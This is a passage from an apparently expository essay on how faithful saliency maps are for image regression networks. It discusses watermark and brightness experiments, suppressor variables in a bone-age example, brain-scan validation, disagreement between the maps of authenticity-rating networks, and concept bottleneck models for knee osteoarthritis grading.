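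For comparison, they calculated the same ratio for a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector. It adds the brightness of a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own brightness. The result is zero where brightness is uniform. For a pixel with a brightness of 0.8, one neighbour at 0.3 and three at 0.8, the result has an absolute value of 0.5.

These are the average ratios for the cat pictures, with the watermark added and without it:

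| Method | Trained with watermark tied to class | Trained with watermark on half of all images | Trained without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 / 1.06 | 1.36 / 1.08 | 1.82 / 1.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 / 1.11 | 1.72 / 1.03 | 2.44 / 1.17 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 / 1.10 | 1.70 / 1.03 | 2.38 / 1.16 |
| Relevance propagation (ε) | 1.97 / 1.17 | 1.76 / 1.08 | 2.32 / 1.19 |
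| Relevance propagation (αβ) | 2.11 / 1.01 | 1.77 / 0.99 | 3.18 / 1.13 |
| Laplace filter (no network) | 1.79 / 1.07 | 1.79 / 1.07 | 1.79 / 1.07 |

The saliency maps gave the watermark extra importance whenever it was in the picture, whatever the network had learned about it. Its presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio (R²), depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been tied to class or spread evenly across classes in training explained only 2% to 3%. For integrated gradients, the edge filter's ratio of 1.79 lies between the ratios of the networks that relied on the watermark and those that didn't.

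The 2 to 3% slightly understates the effect of training, because Clark and colleagues calculated it over pictures with and without the watermark together. With the αβ version, adding the watermark raises the ratio by 1.10 for the networks that relied on it, almost 40% more than the 0.79 for those trained with it on half of all images. In practice, though, a researcher has one network and one map, and can't tell from a rise of 1.10 whether the network relies on the watermark.

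Networks trained on pictures without a watermark gave the watermark the highest ratios. When these networks are included, the training setting explains 8 to 31% of the variation, so the maps do depend on the network. But anyone who took a high ratio as a sign that a network had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut would have wrongly suspected these networks most.

Those high ratios may still be partly faithful, because the unfamiliar watermark affected these networks. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the pictures had one. Measuring how faithful the ratios are would require adding the watermark to each picture and recording how much the output changes. Clark and colleagues report only the AUROC, which can stay the same even when individual outputs change.

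When the watermark always sits in the same place and is associated with dogs, its absence is evidence for a cat. A map of what the network learned should therefore highlight that place even in pictures without a watermark, but the ratios there were close to 1. The results were similar when the watermark's position varied.

### Brightness and the choice of reference image

Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour encoding inverted, so that 0 was the brightest value and 1 the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. Yet Gradient SHAP and the ε version of relevance propagation now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. Integrated gradients did the same in two of the three training settings. Deconvolution and the αβ version still gave the watermark more importance, as did the edge filter,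 which the inversion doesn't affect.

Much of this follows from the formulas. With an all-zero reference image, integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the pixel's value. If the averaged gradient is 0.01 and the watermark brightens a pixel from 0.3 to 0.8, the score rises from 0.003 to 0.008. In the inverted encoding, the same pixel goes from 0.7 to 0.2, and the size of its score falls from 0.007 to 0.002. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) shows that the basic rule of relevance propagation also amounts to multiplying the gradient by the input in many networks.

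Inverting the encoding therefore changes the reference image from black to white. The map then shows how the picture differs from a white image, and a bright watermark differs little from white. Clark and colleagues take the reversal as a sign that these methods follow raw brightness. I think the choice of reference contributes at least as much, since someone asking about a dog in a picture is unlikely to want a comparison with a plain black image.

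Their second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and changed the lightness of whole images. In the setting where lightness depended on class, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. The networks trained on these images reached an AUROC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 when lightness no longer depended on class. Darkness and brightness were equally informative here, so both should have raised the importance of the lightness channel.

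In every training setting, four of the five methods assigned the lightness channel more importance for brighter images and less for darker ones. Deconvolution assigned it more importance for both dark and bright images, and only when lightness had been tied to class, which is what one would want from a saliency map.

### Inputs that help without being informative

A suppressor is an input that carries no information about the target but helps the network remove noise from another input. Suppose hand X-rays vary in exposure, and a network receives two measurements, both expressed in months:

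$$x_1=s+n,\qquad x_2=n$$

Here $s$ is the bone age, $n$ is the error caused by the exposure, $x_1$ comes from the bones and $x_2$ from a patch of background. The exposure has nothing to do with the child's age, so $x_2$ alone can't predict it. But the best predictor is

$$f=x_1-x_2=s$$

For a child with a bone age of 120 months and an exposure error of 15, the inputs are 135 and 15, and the prediction is exactly right. Without the background, the network couldn't separate bone age from exposure error in $x_1$. If the standard deviation is 30 months for bone age and 15 for exposure error, the best linear prediction from $x_1$ alone is typically off by about 13 months.

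The gradients are 1 and −1, so the background looks as important as the bones. Relative to a reference input of (100, 0), the bones contribute +35 months and the background −15. Kindermans and colleagues analyse the same two-input case and point out that the weights depend largely on the noise. If the exposure affected the background twice as strongly, so that $x_2=2n$, the background's best weight would be −0.5, although nothing about bone age had changed.

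Whether the −15 months is an error depends on what "important" means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model from its statistical relation to the target, and argues that only features with such a relation should count as important. By that standard, the background's score is a false positive. But replacing the background with its average value, zero, changes the prediction from 120 to 135 months, and a map that gave the background a score of zero would not show this effect.

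I think the score describes the network correctly but is easy to misread. A reader could wrongly conclude that the background indicates age, or that the network has learned a shortcut. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) notes that explanation methods don't distinguish suppressors from confounders, which, unlike suppressors, vary with the target. If a clinic cropped out the background because the map highlighted it, the network's predictions would get worse. The highlighted background would also lower the map's agreement with a radiologist's scheme, even though the network reads the bones perfectly.

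Kindermans and colleagues propose a way to keep suppressors out of the map. They distinguish the filter, which is how the network extracts the target, from the pattern, which is how the inputs vary with its output:

$$a_j=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(x_j,f)}{\mathrm{var}(f)}$$

In the X-ray example, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). Multiplying them element by element, and then by the output, attributes all 120 months to the bones and none to the background. For this reason, *Integrating across neuroimaging modalities boosts prediction accuracy of cognitive ability*, which predicts test performance from brain data, converts its weights into patterns before interpreting them.

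However, a pattern alone can highlight a feature that the network ignores. Suppose a third input also equals $s$ and the network gives it a weight of zero. Its pattern is 1, so the map would agree with an expert scheme about an input the network doesn't use. Interactions cause the opposite problem because, as *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out, inputs can be informative together but not separately. If the target is high when two patches have the same brightness and low when they differ, neither patch alone may reveal anything about the target, even though neither is noise.

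A simple check is to train a separate network on the background alone. If that network can't predict bone age, but masking the background changes the full network's output, the background is either a suppressor or part of an interaction. Either way, it isn't the kind of shortcut a clinic's label would be.

Suppression doesn't explain most of the watermark result. A network trained with the watermark on half of all images could learn to subtract it from the animal underneath, so it should give the watermark more importance than a network trained without any, but it gave the watermark less. Taking absolute values may still have hidden part of what the networks did. In the X-ray example, raising $n$ from 0 to 15 adds 15 months through one input and removes 15 through the other. These effects cancel in both the prediction and the signed scores, but the absolute scores add up to 30. A network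 that removes a watermark perfectly can therefore appear to rely on it.

### Brain scans with a known source

Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, tested saliency maps on image regression networks using about 45,000 brain scans. They chose targets that depend on one region, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain. Because brain regions vary together, a network could estimate one region's raw volume from other regions. They therefore predicted each measure from the main patterns of variation in the rest of the brain and used only the remainder as the target.

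To check that the remainder depended on its region, they blanked out the region and retrained. For nine of the ten targets, R² fell from between 0.27 and 0.88 to 0.04 or less. For the tenth, the brain stem, R² was 0.31 after retraining.

Grad-CAM often missed the right region. Relevance propagation highlighted large areas outside it and seemed to respond to high-contrast structures such as the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. SmoothGrad located the regions best. On ordinary photographs, however, SmoothGrad did worse than the other two, so a method's performance on photographs doesn't reliably predict its performance on scans.

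Siegel and colleagues suspect that the αβ rule with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$ pulls relevance towards high-contrast boundaries and loses negative effects that matter in regression. The leaf counting study used the same rule, which may partly explain why its maps highlighted the edges of the leaves.

The brain study treats all relevance outside the target region as an error of the map, which may be too strict. Let $s+n$ be the region's raw volume, where $n$ is the part that the rest of the brain predicts. The target is $s$, so a good network would estimate $n$ from the rest of the brain and subtract it, as in the X-ray example. Blanking out the region leaves only $n$, which carries no information about $s$, so R² falls to zero even if the full network uses the whole brain. The ventricles enlarge as the brain shrinks, so a network could plausibly use them to estimate $n$, and some of the relevance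 there may be correct.

### Agreement through contrast

The features that experts define often stand out in the image. Clark and colleagues mention brain lesions and cancer cells as examples, and the eye of a tropical cyclone is another. Suppose a network estimates bone age only from the overall size of the hand. A map that follows contrast would still highlight the edges of the carpals, and so agree with the Tanner-Whitehouse scheme, even though the network ignores those edges.

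Comparing a map with the chance levels calculated earlier doesn't reveal this. The watermark covers 12% of the picture, so a random map would put 12% of its saliency there. When the networks relied on the watermark, integrated gradients put about 23% there for the cat pictures, nearly twice the chance level, but the edge filter put 22% there. An edge filter should therefore be a standard baseline, scored with the same measure and the same smoothing as the map. Sano partly did this by comparing Grad-CAM with image-only maps of faces.

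A map that scores no better than the edge filter may still be right, because a network can use the most conspicuous feature, but the map adds no evidence that it does. A map that scores better than the filter is more informative, but it could still reflect brightness or size instead of edges, so the raw image is worth scoring too.

It is unclear how far the watermark result applies to regression. The networks were small classifiers of one design, the watermark was strong, and the five methods didn't include Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or masking. Grad-CAM multiplies by activations rather than pixel values, but a bright logo could also raise activations. Clark and colleagues used absolute scores, whereas regression studies can keep the sign. Their preprint seems to have had no reply or independent replication by October 2026. The brain study points in a similar direction for relevance propagation,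 but the two studies aren't fully independent because Haufe co-wrote both.

### Two markers on an X-ray

A regression version of the experiment could use one network and two artificial markers on hand X-rays. A faint marker would become more common with age, appearing on 10% of the youngest children's films and 90% of the oldest children's. A bright marker of the same size would appear on half of the films at random, so it would stand out more but carry no information about age.

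After training, the researcher adds each marker separately to test X-rays without either and records the change in the prediction. If the faint marker raises the prediction by 8 months and the bright one by less than 1, a map that reflects the network should attribute about 8 months to the faint marker and almost nothing to the bright one. A map that follows contrast would rank the bright one first. If the faint marker doesn't change the prediction, the network hasn't learned to use it, and the researcher has to make it more informative or easier to detect before testing the maps.

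The scores should keep their signs and be summed over each marker's area, so that a network that cancels out the bright marker isn't mistaken for one that relies on it. The reference input also has to be the one used in the study, such as X-rays of other children. If the reference were the same X-ray without the marker, only the marker's pixels would differ, so integrated gradients would by definition assign the whole change in the network's output to the marker, and the test would be too easy to pass.

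## Image authenticity ratings: similar accuracy, different maps

Even a faithful saliency map describes only the network it came from. If another network predicts the same quantity about as well from other parts of the image, a match with the experts' features may depend on which of the two was trained. Re Depaolini and Hasson compared the maps of 60 image regression networks that predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures.

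### Pictures, ratings and networks

The pictures come from a public collection described in *AIGCIQA2023* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2023). Six text-to-image systems each generated four pictures for each of 100 prompts, and 28 students rated all 2,400 pictures for quality, authenticity and how well they fitted the prompt. Quality meant clarity, colour, contrast and detail. Authenticity meant whether the picture looked real or the student could tell that an AI had made it.

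Re Depaolini and Hasson selected 1,367 pictures by type of prompt and used 138 of them for testing. The pictures they left out had lower authenticity ratings, so the results apply to a somewhat more realistic set.

To turn each picture into a list of features, they used six pretrained networks, or backbones: VGG16, VGG19, ResNet152, DenseNet161, EfficientNetB3 and Barlow Twins (a ResNet-50 trained without labels). They froze the backbones, leaving all the weights unchanged, and trained only a regression head, a few layers that turn the features into a rating. They trained ten heads for each backbone, each with different random starting weights and training pictures.

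### The noise ceiling

On the test pictures, the predictions correlated with the average authenticity ratings at 0.50 to 0.63, depending on the backbone. No network is likely to reach 1, because another group of students would have rated the pictures somewhat differently.

To estimate this noise, one splits the raters into two halves, averages each half's ratings and correlates the two sets of averages. For authenticity the correlation was 0.50. The full group is twice as large as each half, so its average is more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates by how much:

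$$\text{reliability}=\frac{2r}{1+r}=\frac{2\times 0.50}{1+0.50}\approx 0.67$$

The noise ceiling is the square root of this, about 0.82. Even if a network perfectly predicted the average rating of an unlimited number of such students, its predictions would correlate with these ratings at only about 0.82.

The best networks left about 40% of the predictable variation unexplained, even though their correlation of 0.63 was almost 80% of the ceiling. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, which was 0.40 for these networks, compared with a possible 0.67.

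Correlation also doesn't show whether predictions are all too high or too spread out. The root mean squared error ranged from 7.10 points for Barlow Twins to 9.85 for ResNet152, on a scale from 0 to 100. For predictions that have correlation $r$ with the ratings, this error can't be smaller than the ratings' standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Barlow Twins had a correlation of 0.62, so the standard deviation was at most about 9 points. Giving every picture the average rating would produce an error equal to the standard deviation, which is lower than ResNet152's error. "Similar accuracy" best describes Barlow Twins and DenseNet161, which had a correlation of 0.63 and an error of 7.48.

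### Authenticity or quality?

The ratings for authenticity and quality correlated at 0.84, so a network could predict authenticity fairly well by learning only about quality. Re Depaolini and Hasson checked this with a partial correlation, which measures how two quantities vary together after removing what a third one predicts about each. With $A$ for rated authenticity, $\hat A$ for the network's prediction and $Q$ for rated quality, it is

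$$r_{A\hat A\mid Q}=\frac{r_{A\hat A}-r_{AQ}\,r_{Q\hat A}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AQ}^2)(1-r_{Q\hat A}^2)}}$$

Barlow Twins' predictions correlated with authenticity at 0.62 and with quality at 0.60. Authenticity and quality correlated with each other at 0.84, so the partial correlation between predictions and authenticity, controlling for quality, has a numerator of 0.62 − 0.84 × 0.60 = 0.116 and comes to 0.27. Re Depaolini and Hasson calculated the partial correlation for each head separately and got an average of 0.24. The averages for the other non-VGG networks were 0.15 to 0.20.

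The partial correlations for VGG16 and VGG19 were close to zero, at 0.01 and 0.03. Both networks' predictions correlated more strongly with quality than with authenticity, although they had been trained only on authenticity. EfficientNetB3 had the lowest overall correlation of the six networks but the second-highest partial correlation, so accuracy did not reliably indicate what a network had learned.

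The values of 0.15 to 0.24 are statistically significant in the paper's test, which treats the ten heads of a backbone as ten observations. But the heads share that backbone and the same 138 test pictures. The standard error of a single partial correlation on 138 pictures is about 0.09, so the 0.15 for ResNet152 and the 0.16 for DenseNet161 might not replicate on new pictures.

Removing rated quality also doesn't fully remove actual quality, because the ratings are noisy. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) simulates a summer in which hot days increase both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the correlation, but controlling for people's noisy ratings of the heat leaves a correlation of 0.33. The quality ratings in the authenticity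 study had a reliability of 0.76, so some actual quality could likewise remain and be mistaken for authenticity.

The two ratings also share errors, which biases the result in the opposite direction by making the partial correlation subtract too much. If the errors were independent, we would expect the ratings to correlate at no more than √(0.67 × 0.76), or 0.71, but they correlate at 0.84. The students gave both ratings on the same screen, and a student who happened to like a picture probably scored it higher on both.

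Dividing each correlation by its noise ceiling, 0.82 for authenticity and 0.87 for quality, roughly corrects for both problems. For Barlow Twins, this gives 0.76 for authenticity and 0.69 for quality. A network that tracked only quality could not score higher on authenticity than on quality. All four non-VGG networks do, by 0.02 to 0.07, while both VGG networks score lower. This supports the division that Re Depaolini and Hasson found, though the margins are small.

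### When an expert feature has a close correlate

Partial correlation can also test a network against an expert feature scheme. For example, a bone age network's saliency maps may highlight the carpals even though the network estimates age from hand size. To check this, radiologists can grade carpal maturity on each test X-ray, and someone can measure hand length. If the network uses only hand size, its predictions should hardly correlate with the carpal grades after controlling for hand length.

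This comparison favours whichever quantity is measured more precisely. Suppose the predictions follow the true maturity of the carpals exactly, and true maturity correlates with hand length at 0.9. The length measurements are exact, but the radiologists' grades have a reliability of 0.70. The partial correlations are then:

| Quantity | Quantity removed | Partial correlation with the prediction |
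|---|---|---|
| Carpal grade | Hand length | 0.55 |
| Hand length | Carpal grade | 0.75 |

Hand length appears to matter more, even though the network follows the carpals perfectly. The researcher therefore needs repeated gradings to estimate reliability before interpreting either number. Even a correct result shows only what the predictions vary with, so a network that responded to something else that develops in step with the carpals would also pass.

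### Maps of a predicted rating

Re Depaolini and Hasson applied signed Grad-CAM to the predicted rating, along with the masking and LIME methods described earlier. The masking score of a pixel is

$$S(x,y)=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{s\in\{3,17,65\}}\left[f(i)-f(i_{s,x,y})\right]$$

Here $i$ is the picture and $i_{s,x,y}$ is the same picture with a black square $s$ pixels wide centred on pixel $(x, y)$. If the predicted rating is 60 and the three squares lower it to 59.9, 59 and 54, the drops are 0.1, 1 and 6. The score is their average, about 2.4 points, and most of it comes from the largest square.

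LIME's linear model predicts how much masking changes the rating from that of the intact picture, and it gives more weight to masked copies that keep more patches visible. On average, the linear model explained only 44% to 60% of the variation in the networks' outputs, so its maps are approximate.

### Retraining the head and changing the backbone

Maps from the ten heads of one backbone were very similar:

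| Backbone | Correlation with rated authenticity | After removing quality | Similarity of Grad-CAM maps | Similarity of LIME maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.83 |

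The last two columns give the average correlation between two heads' maps for the same picture. For the top 5% of pixels in the Grad-CAM maps, the intersection over union (IoU) ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. Two random selections of that size would have an IoU of about 0.03.

Changing the backbone made a much bigger difference. The Grad-CAM maps of the four non-VGG networks correlated weakly to moderately with each other, and the VGG maps differed from these. LIME maps had low correlations across backbones. Masking maps had average correlations near zero, even between Barlow Twins and DenseNet161, except for the VGG pair, which averaged 0.35. Correlations varied widely between pictures, and on some, masking maps from different backbones correlated above 0.5.

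Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, where many models predict about equally well but explain the data differently. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 24 datasets. Models of the same type mostly agreed on which inputs mattered, but models of different types, such as tree-based and linear ones, often disagreed even when their predictions matched.

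Keeping only the most accurate networks may not make their maps more similar. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), a study of classifiers, varied how close to the best accuracy a network had to be. On image datasets, this hardly changed how similar the maps were.

Stable maps aren't a sign of accurate predictions either. In the authenticity study, a backbone's predictions were not significantly more accurate for the pictures on which its ten maps agreed most than for the rest.

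### Different cues or unreliable maps?

Two networks may have different saliency maps because they use different parts of the image, or because the saliency method misrepresents which parts they use. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) separates these effects by changing either the model or the attribution method while keeping the other fixed. Re Depaolini and Hasson kept each method fixed when they compared backbones, but the same method can still misrepresent different backbones differently.

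The partial correlations show that the VGG networks' predictions vary with image quality and hardly at all with the part of authenticity that quality doesn't explain. This is evidence for different cues that doesn't depend on the maps. Random noise is also unlikely to explain the LIME results. Maps from the same backbone correlated at 0.76 to 0.88, and Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged ten of them before comparing backbones, which would have removed most of the noise that differs between heads.

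Systematic distortions are harder to rule out. For images 224 pixels wide, the layer used for Grad-CAM has a 14×14 grid in VGG and a 7×7 grid in ResNet. VGG also has fully connected layers between its feature maps and the head, the arrangement where Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients can mislead. With masking, the backbones may respond differently to black squares.

The near-zero correlations for masking are the hardest to interpret. Computing one masking map per picture for all 60 networks takes about two hours, so Re Depaolini and Hasson didn't measure how similar these maps are between heads of the same backbone. If those maps were also unrelated, the comparison between backbones would not be evidence about the cues they use.

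A direct test would hide the region that one network's map ranks highest, using several different fills, and run both networks. If only the first network's prediction changes, the networks rely on different regions. If both predictions change by the same amount, the maps exaggerate the difference. I think the evidence that the networks use different cues is good for VGG compared with the other four, but much weaker among those four.

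### Frozen backbones and pruned channels

The Grad-CAM maps agreed closely between heads partly because all ten heads of a backbone received identical feature maps, so their Grad-CAM maps could differ only in how the channels were weighted. VGG16's maps correlated at 0.99 between heads even though its predictions correlated at only 0.84, perhaps because the fixed feature maps largely determine where the highlights fall. The study did not draw maps for heads trained on shuffled ratings, which would show how much agreement the backbone produces by itself.

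Agreement is lower when training changes the whole network. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson and colleagues retrained networks of the same design on chest X-rays with different random seeds or a different order of images. Consistency between explanations averaged about 33% on their measure.

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) trained chest X-ray classifiers starting from ImageNet weights, without freezing the backbones. They compared maps using structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images. For two InceptionV3 networks trained to detect a collapsed lung, similarity ranged from 0.18 with SmoothGrad to 0.64 with XRAI. Between InceptionV3 and DenseNet121, the similarity with XRAI fell to 0.49.

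XRAI was the most consistent of the eight methods tested, but its maps also changed too little when the researchers randomised all the network's weights. Consistent maps can therefore come from the method and the image rather than from what the network learned. An edge filter, which ignores the network, would produce identical maps for every network and get a perfect consistency score.

Re Depaolini and Hasson also removed channels before drawing the Grad-CAM maps. At each step they tried switching off each remaining channel in the last convolutional layer, removed the one whose absence reduced the prediction error most, and stopped when no removal reduced it further. They measured this error on the same 138 test pictures they drew the maps for. Barlow Twins lost 28% of its channels, and its correlation with authenticity rose from 0.62 to 0.80, almost the noise ceiling.

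Re Depaolini and Hasson state that the 0.80 doesn't measure performance on new pictures. The maps explain networks that were adjusted to the ratings of these pictures, while the correlations of 0.50 to 0.63 come from the networks before pruning. Fitting all ten heads to the same 138 ratings may also have made their maps more alike.

### Averaging the networks

Averaging the predictions of all 60 networks gave a correlation of 0.73 and an error of 6.04 points, better than any single architecture. For this ensemble, Re Depaolini and Hasson used validation pictures to decide which channels to prune, so the test pictures remained unseen.

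The improvement also shows how much the networks' predictions differed. The average mean squared error of the single networks equals the ensemble's error plus the average squared distance between their predictions and the ensemble's. The single networks' error averaged about 68 and the ensemble's was 36, so a typical prediction was 5 to 6 points away from the ensemble's. Because the networks predicted different scores for the same images, some of the difference between their maps should be expected.

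Re Depaolini and Hasson also drew masking maps for the ensemble. Hiding a region changes the ensemble's prediction by the average of the changes in its 60 networks, so before any rescaling, the ensemble's map is the signed average of the individual networks' maps. If hiding a region raises the prediction by 4 points in half of the networks and lowers it by 4 in the other half, the region scores zero, although every network responds to it.

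Averaging maps seems to bring out what the networks have in common. In *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) averaged the maps of 85 bird classifiers. The averaged maps matched hand-drawn outlines of the birds better than any single network's maps did, and networks whose maps were closer to the average tended to be more accurate.

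Saliency maps can easily agree on a bird, because the label depends on it and it often stands out from the background. If all the maps follow contrast, averaging them won't remove that effect. Li and colleagues' formula for LIME also squares the scores, which in a regression network would erase whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

### Which network to compare with the experts

Re Depaolini and Hasson didn't compare their maps with an expert feature scheme, so the study can't show how much an agreement score would change with the backbone. The change could be large if the maps differ as much as these do. If each of six backbones independently had a 30% chance of producing maps that seem to match the scheme, the chance of at least one match would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%, so a researcher who tried all six and published the best match would have learned little from it.

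A validation study should therefore choose several architectures in advance and report the agreement score for each. If only one network's maps match the expert-defined features, the result supports at most a claim about that network. That may be enough for a clinic that uses a single fixed network, as long as the maps are faithful, but the clinic would have to repeat the check after replacing or retraining the network.

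The material for such a test already exists for the authenticity ratings. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Assessment for AI Generated Images with Instruction Tuning*, had people grade the geometric distortion in the same 2,400 pictures and name the distorted part. For a picture of green peppers, one note describes a distorted stalk. Someone would still have to outline the distorted parts. A distortion should make a picture look less authentic, so its region should have a negative score. One could then count how often each of the six backbones gives the region a negative score.

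### From the network to the people who rated

Psychologists would like to use these maps to learn how people judge authenticity. This requires that the network predicts the ratings, that the map shows which features the network uses, and that people use the same features. The VGG networks show how the last condition can fail. They predicted authenticity about as well as some of the other networks, but apparently did so by relying on image quality. Even a faithful map of a VGG network would therefore mostly show where the picture looks sharp or blurred.

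Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that explanations from networks that successfully predict behaviour are only weak evidence about how people think. They don't claim that all the maps are wrong. One backbone may be close to human judgement, or several may each capture part of it, but the maps can't show which of these is true.

Evidence from people is also hard to collect. Asking them to mark the authentic parts of a picture assumes that authenticity has a location, but the lighting of the whole scene may look wrong. Their eyes may follow whatever stands out, whether or not it affects their rating. The written notes about distorted parts record what people could put into words, which may differ from what determined their rating. Repairing the pepper's stalk and asking new raters to judge the picture would show whether the distortion had lowered the original ratings, and all six backbones could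 be tested on the same edited picture.

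## Knee X-rays: testing the named feature instead of its location

A saliency map can locate a feature by showing that a network responds to the knee joint. Identifying the feature also requires finding which property of the joint changes the output. Knee X-rays suit this task because radiologists have scored several named properties, such as the width of the gap between the bones, on thousands of them.

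Doctors rate knee osteoarthritis, a disease that wears away the joint's cartilage, on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe). The grade depends mainly on how much the gap between the thigh and shin bones has narrowed, bone spurs at the edges of the joint, and sclerosis, a hardening of the bone under the cartilage. These features lie close together, so if one network estimated the grade from the width of the gap and another from the size of the spurs, coarse Grad-CAM maps of both could highlight the same joint and overlap equally well with a radiologist's outline. But on a knee with a narrow gap and no spurs, the first network might output 3 and the second 1.

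### Predicting the radiologists' features first

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built expert-named features, called concepts, into the network. One part of the model, $g$, predicts the concepts from the image $x$. A second part, $f$, computes the final output, $f(g(x))$, from those predictions alone.

The researchers used 36,369 single-knee X-rays from 4,172 people in the Osteoarthritis Initiative study. They treated the grade as a number, which makes their model an image regression network. Because they merged grades 0 and 1, the target ran from 0 to 3. The ten features were narrowing on the inner and outer sides of the knee, plus spurs and sclerosis on each side of both bones. They dropped eight others, such as cysts, because too few X-rays showed them.

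A ResNet-18 predicted the ten features, and a small three-layer network turned them into a grade. Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways:

- **Independent:** $f$ learns from the radiologists' feature scores, and $g$ learns to predict those scores separately.
- **Sequential:** $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from its predictions.
- **Joint:** both learn together by minimising the error in the grade plus $\lambda$ times the error in the features.

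| Network | Root mean squared error of the grade |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 |

Reducing the whole image to ten numbers therefore did not lower accuracy. The sequential version matched the ordinary network's accuracy with about a quarter of the training data.

The knee grade is an easy case, however, because radiologists use these same features to assign it. The way the data were prepared ties the features even more closely to the grade. Readers had scored spurs and sclerosis only in people with a grade of at least 2 in one knee at some point, and Koh and colleagues entered zeros for everyone else. Some zeros therefore mean only that the grade was low, not that a reader looked for spurs and found none.

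### Correcting a predicted feature

A bottleneck also lets a radiologist change one feature and see how the grade changes. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted features with the scores in the dataset, so no radiologist worked with the network. Correcting two of the ten features cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent version did best with all ten corrected, which makes sense because its second part had learned from the radiologists' scores.

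In one joint network, with $\lambda$ set to only 0.01, corrections slightly increased the error. Its ten numbers no longer matched the features closely enough for replacing them with true scores to help.

Correcting a score changes the output only if the output depends on that score, so it tests something a saliency map can't. But it tests only $f$. It won't reveal whether $g$ estimated the size of a spur from the width of the gap.

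### A spur score that contains the grade

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) showed that a predicted feature can contain much more information than its name suggests. They trained bottlenecks on the knee data with one feature at a time. For comparison, they predicted the grade from the radiologists' true score for that feature, without the image.

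| Source of the feature values | Error with one feature (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' true scores | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |

With a single feature, the joint network predicted the grade far better than that feature's true value allows, so it must have passed other information about the grade through the same number. This is easy because radiologists' scores come in steps, while the network can output any value. If a spur's true score is 1, the network could output 0.9 when the disease looks mild and 1.1 when it looks severe. The feature error would be only 0.1, but $f$ could recover the severity from the decimals.

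Training doesn't reward the independent and sequential versions for doing this, since $g$ never receives the grade. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only version that works as intended. Even so, the sequential network's error was below that of the true scores for nine of the ten features, by up to 0.09. This is probably because, when a spur is unclear in the image, $g$ predicts a higher score if the knee looks worn overall. The prediction then reflects general severity as well as the spur.

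### Birds' legs and birds' eyes

Margeloiu and colleagues also asked whether the predicted features come from the right part of the image. Their published saliency maps cover only a bird classifier, which predicts 112 attributes and then one of 200 species. The map for "wing pattern" highlighted the entire bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg whether they were made with integrated gradients, SmoothGrad or plain gradients. The researchers conclude that the concepts don't correspond to anything meaningful in the image, but they suspect that saliency methods may be poorly suited to checking this. If so, the maps are weak evidence for the conclusion.

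The bird labels suggest another explanation. Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so all crows had black wings in the training data. A network can therefore recognise the species from the head and infer the colour of the legs. Training does little to make it use the legs themselves, which aren't visible in some photographs. Knee features vary between X-rays with the same grade, so this shortcut is less reliable for knees, although spurs, narrowing and sclerosis still tend to occur together.

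Later work on birds supports the concern. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) used layer-wise relevance propagation and found that it often assigned relevance to the bird's eye for quite different attributes. A viewer who saw only the map for an eye attribute would think the network had used the right part of the image.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, avoided saliency maps and covered parts of the image instead. They compared how much a predicted attribute changed when they masked its own part and when they masked an unrelated part. All three networks here are classifiers:

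| Images | Own part masked | Unrelated part masked |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Artificial shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |

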